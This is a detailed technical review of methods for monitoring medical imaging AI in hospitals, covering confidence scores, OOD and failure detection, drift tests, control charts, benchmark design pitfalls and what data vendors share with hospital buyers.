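The estimated sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 18) = 77%. If the negative predictive value is actually 99%, there are only 9 missed bleeds and the sensitivity is 87%. An error of one percentage point in the negative predictive value therefore changes the estimated sensitivity by ten points.

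Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, with between 112,120 and 223,228 images each. They trained models on each collection to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, then estimated each model's performance on all three. On held-out images from the training collection, the estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On the other two collections, they were off by about 5 points, an error too large to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%.

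The confusion-matrix version of ATC did best overall. Average confidence was far off for positive predictive value, probably because the models were poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling brought no clear improvement.

The researchers also simulated a covariate shift. They added two white bars to the X-rays so that, in 80% of the training images, the presence or absence of the bars matched that of fluid. The model could then use the bars as a shortcut. As the researchers reduced the share of test images in which the bars matched the diagnosis, the model's real performance fell, and the estimates fell too, but not far enough to match it.

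Changes in prevalence caused worse problems. The share of X-rays with fluid was 38% in the original data, and the researchers varied it from 5% to 95%. The further it moved from 38%, the further the estimates diverged from the truth.

For example, if a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, its positive predictive value falls from 85% to 32% when prevalence falls from 38% to 5%. If its false alarms have the same confidence scores as its true ones, the scores of its alarms don't change with prevalence, so ATC and DoC still estimate 85%. In practice, false alarms usually have somewhat lower scores, so the estimate falls, but it may not fall far enough.

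Prevalence can change this much within months. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* followed an AI tool in 12 US hospitals. COVID-19 was present in 20.4% of 683 X-rays from one week in November 2020 and in 4.8% of 5,335 from January to March 2021. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later set included only X-rays that had triggered the tool's decision support.

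### Trying each possible label

SUDO, short for pseudo-label discrepancy, estimates whether the cases in one range of scores mostly belong to one class. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, describe the method. For a bleed detector, the steps are:

1. Take a sample of new, unlabelled scans with scores between, say, 0.8 and 0.9.
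2. Provisionally label them all "bleed", and add an equal number of training scans known to show no bleed.
3. Train a small classifier to separate the two groups, and measure its AUROC on held-out scans with known answers.
4. Repeat with the provisional label "no bleed" and training scans known to show a bleed.
5. Subtract one AUROC from the other.

If nearly all the new scans show a bleed, labeling them "bleed" gives the classifier good examples to learn from. If they are labeled "no bleed", it has to separate bleeds from other bleeds and learns little of use. The AUROCs might be 0.85 and 0.55, a difference of 0.30. If half the new scans show a bleed, either label is wrong for half of them, and the difference is close to zero. A hospital could send every case in that range to a human expert.

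Kiyasseh and colleagues tried this on 656 photographs of skin lesions with two models. Both had done well on their original data but had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.67 on these photographs. The researchers divided each model's scores into ten ranges and compared each range's SUDO value with its share of malignant lesions. The correlation was 0.76 for one model. For the other, the paper's text gives 0.84 and a figure caption gives 0.94. The correlation was 0.79 on 85,054 images of lymph node tissue from a hospital not in the training data.

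SUDO was also used on a model that estimates from oncology notes how much illness limits a patient's daily life. For notes without a known answer, SUDO had a correlation of 0.97 with the patients' median survival time across ten score ranges. It marked 3,729 of 16,884 predictions as unreliable.

These correlations are high, but they do not show how much SUDO adds, because a model's own score usually also rises with the share of positive cases. SUDO may also work less well when hospitals differ. Each comparison uses unlabelled scans from the new hospital and labelled scans from the training data, so the classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. It would then do badly with either label, and SUDO would mark good predictions as unreliable.

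SUDO needs labelled training cases and the primary model's scores, but not its weights or embeddings. The held-out labels must be accurate. When Kiyasseh and colleagues randomly flipped half of them in simulated data, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

### Testing whether recent inputs have changed

A drift test compares recent inputs, embeddings or outputs with a reference set, such as the training data. It calculates how likely a difference this large would be if both came from the same distribution, but it doesn't estimate accuracy.

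Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used a common version on chest X-rays. They took 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, converted each image's embedding into a set of nonlinear features and measured the distance between the two groups' averages, which approximates the maximum mean discrepancy. They then pooled the 400 images and measured the distance again for each of 999 random splits into two groups of 200. If 20 of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 20) / (1 + 999) = 0.021, which raises an alarm because it is below the threshold of 0.05.

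A second way is to train a network to tell recent images from reference images. If it does better than chance on held-out images, the two groups differ. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared this classifier-based test with two others on 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California. One used a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, and the other compared the distributions of the primary model's outputs.

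The classifier-based test did best overall. With 500 images from each group for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a switch to images of barely adequate quality or to patients who also had other eye diseases. Such switches matter because the primary model did worse on lower-quality images. The model's sensitivity to diabetic eye disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

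In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran a retrospective simulation on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their primary model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and their drift test compared its outputs over time and between groups. The drift test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The drift test did not detect a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It also found no shift when the researchers treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but a moving 14-day window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

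Subasri and colleagues then used the drift alarms to decide when to retrain the model, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. That is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model would have scored at most 0.56 without retraining, little better than guessing.

### Turning daily values into alarms

Control charts, which the Mayo Clinic uses for weekly counts, can also track drift if a hospital plots a daily value such as the average distance between that day's scans and the training data. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen level and detects important changes as quickly as possible.

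A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when one day's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations. For upward changes, its running total is:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's value, μ is the normal mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, commonly four standard deviations.

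Suppose the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. If the daily value rises to 11 and stays there, S grows by 0.5 a day and passes the limit of 4 on the ninth day. The three-sigma chart raises no alarm because its limit is 13. If the value jumps to 14 instead, the three-sigma chart raises an alarm on the first day and CUSUM on the second.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), FDA researchers Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested both charts on 60 simulated days of 100 images each. Up to 1% of the images were foreign for the first 30 days, and then the share rose to between 2% and 5%, depending on the experiment. Each day's value was the average similarity between that day's image embeddings and the average training embedding.

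| Foreign images | Foreign images flagged one by one | Familiar images correctly left unflagged | Time until CUSUM alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT slices in the wrong orientation | 98.5% | 88.4% | 2 days |
| CTs, bone X-rays and others among chest X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% | Same day |
| Children's chest X-rays among adults' | 85.4% | 85.1% | Rapid, but with false alarms before the change |

In the CT experiment, the three-sigma chart raised no alarm until day 34 and none on most of the following days, because a few unusual images barely change the average of 100. CUSUM was much better at detecting a small, lasting change.

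Flags on single images are less useful here than they seem from the percentages. If 4 of 100 X-rays show children, the method flags about 3 of the 4 children and 14 of the 96 adults, so roughly four in five flags are false.

The CT experiment was also easier than real use, because the researchers trained the network on labelled examples of the wrong orientations. The experiments show that the charts can detect changed inputs, but they did not measure a diagnostic model's errors, so they do not show whether these changes make such a model less accurate.

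### Harmless shifts and undetected harm

Badea and colleagues tested whether drift alarms indicate harm. They used two public chest X-ray models whose last layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix. Some changes to the embedding don't affect the result of this multiplication, like changes to the second number in the earlier two-number example.

The researchers made six changes of this kind, none of which changed the models' outputs. The drift test on embeddings raised an alarm for all six, while the same test on outputs raised none. The researchers also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The embedding test detected 97% of these alterations and the output test 52%. However, the size of the embedding shift did not predict how much the models' stated probabilities worsened.

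Real shifts can also be harmless. In the study by Koch and colleagues, the primary model detected 66% of referable eye disease in both women and men, so a switch to only female patients would be a real shift but would not change the model's sensitivity.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. A drift test on images and outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC for 14 findings stayed stable. This is weaker evidence that the shift was harmless, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. An average can also hide a loss on individual findings. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but individual scores varied more.

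A drift test can also miss changes that make a model's predictions worse. In an experiment with two other networks, Badea and colleagues changed the embeddings so that the raw outputs rose by a fixed amount for every patient. The four larger changes made the stated probabilities less accurate. The output test detected all four, but the embedding test missed every change, large or small.

None of these tests can detect a concept shift in which only the correct answers change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before there was a COVID-19 vaccine to predict deaths from the disease. Once most patients are vaccinated, the model greatly overestimates their risk. If nothing in its inputs reflects vaccination, ATC and DoC still estimate the same accuracy as before.

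No single monitor was best for every kind of harm. In the main experiment by Badea and colleagues, the shift in a model's average output probability best predicted how much its probabilities worsened. The embedding test best predicted loss of AUROC, while the probability shift did worse than assuming the average loss from other alterations. The two main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73, and software made all the alterations, so the ranking may differ in hospitals.

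### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases needed to detect drift depends mostly on how visible the change is. The table shows how often Koch and colleagues' classifier-based test detected three complete switches in the patients or images, after training on 1,000 images from each group. The columns give the number of additional images used for testing.

| Recent images come only from | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
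| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of barely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for women are close to the 5% false alarm rate, so the test detected nothing. Its detection rate rose to 79% with 30,000 training images. At the other extreme, detecting photographs too poor to interpret took only 100 training images and about 50 images for the test.

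Partial changes are harder to detect. Kore and colleagues gradually replaced part of a mixed sample with X-rays of men. The test never raised an alarm with 500 images in each group, but with 4,000 it raised one once men made up an extra 40% of the sample. It detected a shift toward young adults when they replaced 5% of the sample, but a shift toward patients over 65 only at 30%. A hospital could therefore get an early warning about a change in one group of patients but not in another.

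The Veterans Affairs teleradiology programme processed about 137 head CTs a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month. For the test on blood results and other records, Subasri and colleagues got the best results with 1,000 hospital encounters. SUDO worked with 50 cases per score range, or 500 for ten ranges. ATC can give an estimate from any number of cases, but with 200 cases and an estimate of 90%, chance alone adds an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points either way.

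More frequent testing detects drift sooner but raises more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate raises about 18 a year when nothing has changed. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels, so each false alarm could lead the hospital to pay for a round of labelling.

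## What research benchmarks measure

Most evidence that monitors work comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a rule for scoring methods on them, which lets researchers compare many methods under the same conditions. The meaning of a good result depends on the rule. Some benchmarks score a monitor on how well it picks out foreign inputs (OOD detection), and others on how well it picks out the primary model's wrong predictions (failure detection).

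### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

Suppose a model processes 1,000 familiar images and 100 foreign ones, with these results:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar image | 900: no flag needed for either task | 100: flag needed for failure detection only |
| Foreign image | 70: flag needed for OOD detection only | 30: flag needed for both tasks |

A monitor that flags all the foreign images and nothing else is perfect at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 1. But it catches only 30 of the 130 wrong predictions, and 70 of its 100 flags are on correct predictions, so its AUROC for failure detection is 0.58. A monitor that flags all the wrong predictions and nothing else is perfect at failure detection, but its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.60.

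*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that the stated purpose of most papers on OOD detection is to find the model's errors, but that they test something else. An OOD benchmark counts the 100 wrong predictions on familiar images as cases the monitor should not flag, so flagging them lowers a monitor's score.

Researchers also have to decide which images count as foreign. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a model that tells apes from bears and is given an image of a breed of ape that was missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether that image is foreign, even though they can check whether the model labeled it an ape.

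### Nine confidence scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues tested failure detection on six medical imaging datasets. Three contain tiny images, 28 by 28 pixels, of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs on abdominal CT. The other three contain chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The test images mostly came from the same sources as the training images, though those of colon tissue came from different clinical centres.

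The nine scores included the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet. Two others estimate uncertainty about the network's weights, one combines the softmax outputs for all the classes, and one replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. Where possible, the researchers computed the scores from the same trained network so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

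None of the other scores consistently beat the softmax score. This held when the researchers repeated the test with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that needed the most computation to retrain. The softmax score had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, clearly better than guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct predictions, it still missed a very large share of the errors on most datasets.

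Accuracy and error detection need separate measures, as results from ensembles show. On the CT organs, accuracy rose from 90.2% for a single network to 92.1% for an ensemble, but across the datasets the ensemble's confidence was not consistently better at picking out its remaining mistakes.

TrustScore did well on four datasets and much worse on kidney cells and pneumonia. In plots of the embeddings, the classes were less clearly separated for those two. If the classes are mixed, a patient has close neighbours from both, so the TrustScore is near 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

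### Why calibration results don't carry over

Some methods in the comparison had a good record on calibration. Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to show why this need not help with finding errors. They drew 10,000 cases and gave each a random probability *x* of being predicted correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two imaginary models make the same predictions but state different confidences:

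- Model 1: confidence = *x*
- Model 2: confidence = 0.9 + 0.1*x*

When an answer has a 20% chance of being right, Model 1 assigns it 20% confidence and Model 2 assigns it 92%. Model 2 is overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.45 against 0.02 for Model 1. But both models rank the cases in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

### Damaged images, other hospitals and unseen classes

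The softmax score may have had an advantage in that comparison because most of the test images were familiar. Jaeger and colleagues covered more sources of failure. They trained networks on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and lymph node tissue, and tested them on familiar images, images with blur or noise, unseen subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes.

Research benchmarks mainly measure the error rate among the predictions that a monitor lets through, averaged over every possible cutoff. Suppose a model's five predictions, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rate is 0% among the top one or two, 33% among the top three, 25% among the top four and 40% among all five, which averages 20%. A confidence score that ranked both errors last would lower the average to 13%.

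The table gives this average for one large network on small everyday photographs.

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| With blur, noise and similar damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Mixed with photographs from other classes | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Mixed with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across all six collections, the softmax score or its Monte Carlo dropout version performed best or close to best in every kind of test except the one with new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection performed better mainly when the new classes looked nothing like the old ones.

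Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons accidentally understate how well the softmax score performs. Computers usually store a network's outputs with 32 bits of precision. On one collection, 82% of the large network's softmax scores rounded to exactly 1, so those predictions could no longer be ranked against each other. The score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. Some published improvements over the softmax score may therefore come from rounding.

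Bernhardt and colleagues avoid the average error rate because it also falls when the primary model becomes more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since some monitors change the model. On two collections in their tests, ConfidNet ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout made the model itself more accurate and let fewer errors through. A developer building the model and monitor together should care about the combined result, while a hospital adding a monitor to a finished model needs to know how well the monitor ranks that model's errors.

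In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. Again no method beat the softmax baselines, and the dropout version did best overall. But the baselines could still fail badly. On skin lesions, the softmax score's average error rate was 0.5% for familiar images and 49.3% for lesion subtypes missing from training. The best method lowered the second figure only to 45.5%.

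The results also varied between hospitals. One method that trains the network to estimate its own confidence beat all the others on skin images from a New York cancer centre, but did poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital. A good result at one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well at another.

### Moving from photographs to medical images

OOD benchmarks give a different ranking, and it changes with the data. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Berger, Paschali and colleagues tested the same methods on ordinary photographs and on chest X-rays. When the familiar images were photographs of ten kinds of object and the foreign ones were house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance performed best among the scores that use a single network.

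For the X-rays, the researchers trained a network to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and used X-rays showing fractures as the unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than the softmax score at detecting the fracture images, and shrinking the embedding did not help. The embeddings of the fracture images largely overlapped with those of the two familiar classes, which were not clearly separated from each other either.

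ODIN performed best on X-rays. It changes each pixel slightly to make the predicted class more likely, then takes the softmax score. The change should raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN's AUROC was 0.84 in the fracture test and 0.86 in a second test with other diseases.

ODIN did not repeat this success in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which compared 24 methods on 14 datasets. The benchmark covers three tasks: finding dividing cells in tissue, recognising instruments in gallbladder surgery and detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. ODIN averaged only 0.54 on foreign images that resembled familiar ones, such as cells from other tumours, different surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

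Methods based on embeddings ranked higher on these medical images than on ImageNet photographs, while methods based on softmax scores or raw outputs ranked lower. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the softmax score. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their embeddings may form tighter clusters.

The softmax score failed partly because the networks assigned higher scores to some foreign images than to familiar ones. When the surgical network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average softmax score was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs.

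The top method in *OpenMIBOOD*, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, averaged 0.96. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The method separated foreign cells almost perfectly when both the tumour and the scanner were different, but did much worse when the tumour differed but the scanner and laboratory were the same. It uses early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so it was probably detecting how the images were made.

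The Mahalanobis distance may have done so badly in the study by Berger and colleagues because the foreign X-rays came from the same collection as the familiar ones, so there was no change of hospital to detect.

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025), the softmax score beat the Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin, the opposite of the ranking in *OpenMIBOOD*. The familiar images were abdominal CT slices, and the foreign ones ranged from the same organs seen from another angle to blood cells.

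### Patient records

Hospitals also run models on tables of measurements. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) gives results for 24 detectors and reports that detection methods for such data struggle with subtle shifts. The researchers used records of 54,826 patients from one intensive-care database and 18,180 from another, and trained networks to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data.

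When one database was treated as familiar and another as foreign, the best methods detected the foreign data almost perfectly. When a single database was split by age, with patients over 70 as the familiar group and younger adults as the foreign one, nearly every method performed close to chance. The benchmark did not test whether the methods could find wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether missing the younger patients matters.

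The table compares the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance on these OOD benchmarks. The figures are AUROCs, and those for patient records are for one of the three network types tested.

| Familiar cases | Foreign cases | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of objects | House numbers | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart or collapsed lung | X-rays: fractures | 0.68 | 0.58 |
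| Tissue from one tumour type | Tissue from other tumours | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and operations | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Brain MRI, healthy or Alzheimer's | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Abdominal CT slices | Other medical images | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Intensive-care records | Records from another database | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Patients over 70 | Younger adults, same database | 0.47 | 0.52 |

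One row of the table is not enough to predict which score does better in the next. The good results for the Mahalanobis distance are consistent with the finding that the softmax score is hard to beat, because that finding is about wrong predictions and this table is about foreign cases.

### Results from 2026

The softmax score may be losing its lead in failure detection, at least on ordinary photographs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduces CANARY, a score that measures whether the embedding features to which the softmax score is insensitive are typical of the predicted class. Across five networks, CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images, and the gains were largest where the softmax score was weakest. If CANARY does as well on medical images, the older conclusion in favor of the softmax score will need revising.

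In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a network that sorts photographs into ten classes was 92.4% accurate, with an average confidence of 98.1%. Plain distance in the embedding detected the network's errors less well than the softmax score, and combining the two was worse than using the softmax score alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones.

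Detectors have also done poorly in newer medical studies. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted survival from CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. It trained models on scans with one setting, such as 2 mm slices, and tested them on scans with another, such as 2.5 mm. Predictions generally became less accurate, but several standard detectors had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.49, so they tended to rate the familiar scans as more foreign. This may be partly because the detectors were built for classifiers. Each test also had only 100 familiar and 100 foreign scans, so a single AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

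*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) addresses a question closer to the one a hospital would ask. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, a network classified each of up to 12 findings as present or absent. Between 47% and 66% of its "present" classifications were wrong.

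The simplest score was the margin, the distance between the network's raw output and its decision threshold. It was the best single score in five of six combinations of network and site, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 for detecting false positives. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of one network's positive answers with the largest margins reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, which is useful but far from reliable.

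The researchers also tried heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. For one network, heat maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A monitor that had learned the training hospital's pattern therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored heat maps. Any monitor that learns to recognize errors from one hospital's data could have the same problem elsewhere.

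### Design choices that flatter a monitor

High scores are easiest to get when the unfamiliar test images are obviously different from the training images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy at telling 50 brain MRI scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. According to the paper, brain CTs and damaged MRI scans would be harder to distinguish.

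A high score for detecting foreign images can mean little. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from images paired with text. One general-purpose model detected everyday photographs as foreign with an AUROC of 0.99, even though it could not classify the medical images at all.

Images that a benchmark labels "near" can still be easy to tell apart from the familiar ones. Lotfi and colleagues introduced a method that estimates the density of the training embeddings, and its AUROC averaged 0.90 on their "near" foreign images. But more than half of those were chest X-rays, which look quite different from the familiar CT slices. The method's overall AUROC was 0.94 in that benchmark and 0.85 in a second one, which the team built from brain scans to imitate clinical differences such as motion artefacts,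 children's scans and other diseases.

A monitor's benchmark score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the 1,000 familiar images in the first table appear alongside 1,000 images from unknown classes, all of which the model must get wrong. The monitor that flags every foreign image now catches 1,000 of the 1,100 errors with no false flags. Its AUROC for failure detection rises from 0.58 to 0.95, although the monitor is the same. A half-and-half mix also understates the share of flags that would be false when foreign images are rare. The brain MRI system wrongly flagged 2% of familiar scans, so if one scan in 1,000 were foreign, about 20 of every 21 flags would be false.

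Many researchers tune their methods on the same kind of foreign data they later test on. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned on separate images, but took them from the same foreign collections as the test images. Their top method also used foreign examples to decide how much weight to give each layer. A hospital can't tune this way for a scanner it will buy in three years, because it has no images from that scanner yet. Shin and Kim avoided this problem by choosing every setting on familiar data.

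Researchers also remove awkward cases. Berger and colleagues used only X-rays on which the familiar and foreign diseases did not occur together, whereas a real patient can have both a fracture and a collapsed lung. Gutbrod and colleagues left out poor-quality stroke scans and, for two of their surgical datasets, video frames with more than one instrument. Removing these cases isolates the change the researchers wanted to study, but the results then provide little evidence about the removed cases, which may be the ones where a monitor is most needed.

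A method can have a high AUROC even when no threshold works well. The method from Lotfi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.94, but it had to flag 36% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the foreign ones. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.86 and had to flag every familiar image to catch as many, probably because many scores had rounded to exactly 1. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the Mahalanobis distance missed 51% of the similar-looking foreign images and the softmax score missed 92% when the threshold left 95% of familiar images unflagged.

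A threshold set at one hospital can also fail at another, whether it is the monitor's threshold or the primary model's. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, one primary model still ranked X-rays well for fluid in the lungs at Stanford, with an AUROC above 0.82. But at the threshold set at the training hospital, it found 0.8% of cases at Stanford, down from 42.4%.

### What easy benchmarks are good for

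Easy tests are still worth running because a monitor that fails one is unlikely to succeed in a hospital. They need no new patients, take little time and let other researchers check the result with the same data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a public database and multiplied one measurement in a patient's record by 1,000, as might happen if someone entered the wrong unit. One network usually became more confident, and its softmax score detected the altered records with an AUROC of only 0.17. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.91.

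*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that diagnostic systems often receive images irrelevant to their task and may return a probability anyway. It also suggests that distinguishing retinal photographs from other images may be fairly easy, and examines whether the task requires deep learning. If a simple filter can stop irrelevant images, a hospital should have one, even if it misses subtler errors.

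Detecting a new scanner can also be a reasonable goal in itself. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training data are often too limited to make a model robust to every change, so knowing that a change has occurred may be more useful. A benchmark for that purpose should test OOD detection, but its result does not measure the share of wrong predictions that the monitor will catch.

### What would predict clinical performance better

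A more informative test would use consecutive patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, including those with poor or misrouted scans. The researchers would set the monitor's threshold beforehand, using only data available to a hospital at that point. They would establish the correct answers without relying on the AI, then count the errors caught and the correct predictions flagged. They should count missed disease and false alarms separately, and test the softmax score in the same way. The test should cover several hospitals, since a method can do well at one and badly at another.

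Some recent studies use parts of this design. Chapagai and colleagues fitted their combined scores only at the training hospital, then counted errors at other hospitals against answers from panels of three to five radiologists. However, the test data came from research collections, and the Stanford collection had only 720 X-rays. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) uses distance to detect when a model has outlined a structure badly, rather than to detect scans unlike the training data.

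The main obstacle is having too few cases. Researchers need about 96 missed bleeds to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share that a monitor catches. The detector in the Veterans Affairs study missed 384 bleeds in 58,321 scans, so finding 96 would take about 14,600 scans with reliable answers. The breast ultrasound test by Bernhardt and colleagues had about 156 images, and at 74% accuracy the model made only about 41 errors of any kind.

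## Who has the data, weights and outputs that a monitor needs

Researchers who test a monitor usually have the primary model's training cases, its weights and every number it computes. A hospital that buys a closed product has its own scans and radiology reports, and whatever the product displays. How much this limits the hospital depends on the monitoring method.

### What each method needs

Setup is the work that someone does once, before the monitor processes any new patients.

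| Method | Needed at setup | Stored for use | Needed for new patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled training cases and their embeddings | Class means and a covariance matrix | Embedding |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, density | Training cases and their embeddings; labels for some versions | One embedding per case; labels for some versions | Embedding |
| TrustScore | Labelled cases | Embeddings or raw inputs, with labels | Embedding or raw input, and the prediction |
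| Temperature scaling | Held-out labelled cases and the model's raw outputs | One number | Raw outputs or probabilities |
| ConfidNet | Labelled cases, weights and outputs | A second network | The scan |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out labelled cases and their class scores | One cut-off, or one per class | A score for each class |
| ATC and DoC | Held-out labelled cases and their confidence scores | A cut-off, or two averages | Confidence scores for a batch |
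| SUDO | Labelled training and held-out cases | The same cases | Inputs and scores for a batch |
| Drift tests | Reference inputs, embeddings or outputs | The same reference data | The same kind of data for a batch |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A model trained with dropout | Nothing extra | The scan and the weights |
| Deep ensemble | Training cases | Several networks | The scan |

Many of these methods don't need the raw training cases once they are in use. For example, the class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance would take up only about 1 MB for the bleed detector with 512-number embeddings. The vendor has the training scans, so it could calculate the means and matrix before release. The product already computes an embedding for each new scan, so it could show a distance beside each result without the hospital ever handling the training data. For temperature scaling or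 conformal prediction, the vendor would need to add only one or two numbers.

Nearest-neighbour methods are harder to build in, because the product would have to contain an embedding for every training patient. The file would be only about 38 MB, but each embedding describes one person, and someone might be able to recover personal details from it. An average over thousands of patients reveals much less about any one of them. In their review of regulation, González and colleagues say that protecting privacy includes checking how much information a person could extract from a trained model, and the same check would make sense for stored embeddings.

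A vendor would do best to calculate such a summary when it trains the model. A retrained network produces different embeddings, so the means must be recalculated from the training cases, and by then the vendor may not have all of them. González and colleagues point out that data-protection law in the United States and the European Union can later make part of the training data unavailable.

A hospital can run a drift test without the vendor's help if it uses its own scans from an earlier month as the reference. The test then detects changes since that month, but it can't show whether the hospital's patients ever resembled those in the training data.

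### Why buyers lack them

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason. Fang and colleagues note in their policy brief that vendors often hesitate to reveal details of their models' inner components. A competitor could copy a model from its weights, and a large set of labelled scans is expensive to build.

A vendor willing to share its training scans may not be allowed to, because they are medical records. European data-protection principles call for storing and transferring as little patient data as possible. Licences can also restrict how scans are used. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) offers its head CT collection for academic and non-commercial use only, so a company could not simply sell a monitor trained on it.

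Some products also don't show a confidence score. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examines two products from the company Aidoc that look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologist sees a single yes-or-no flag for each scan, and the exported results contain nothing more. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* examines a bleed detector from Siemens Healthineers that displays either "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". An extended prototype also gives a confidence score, so Siemens can evidently produce one.

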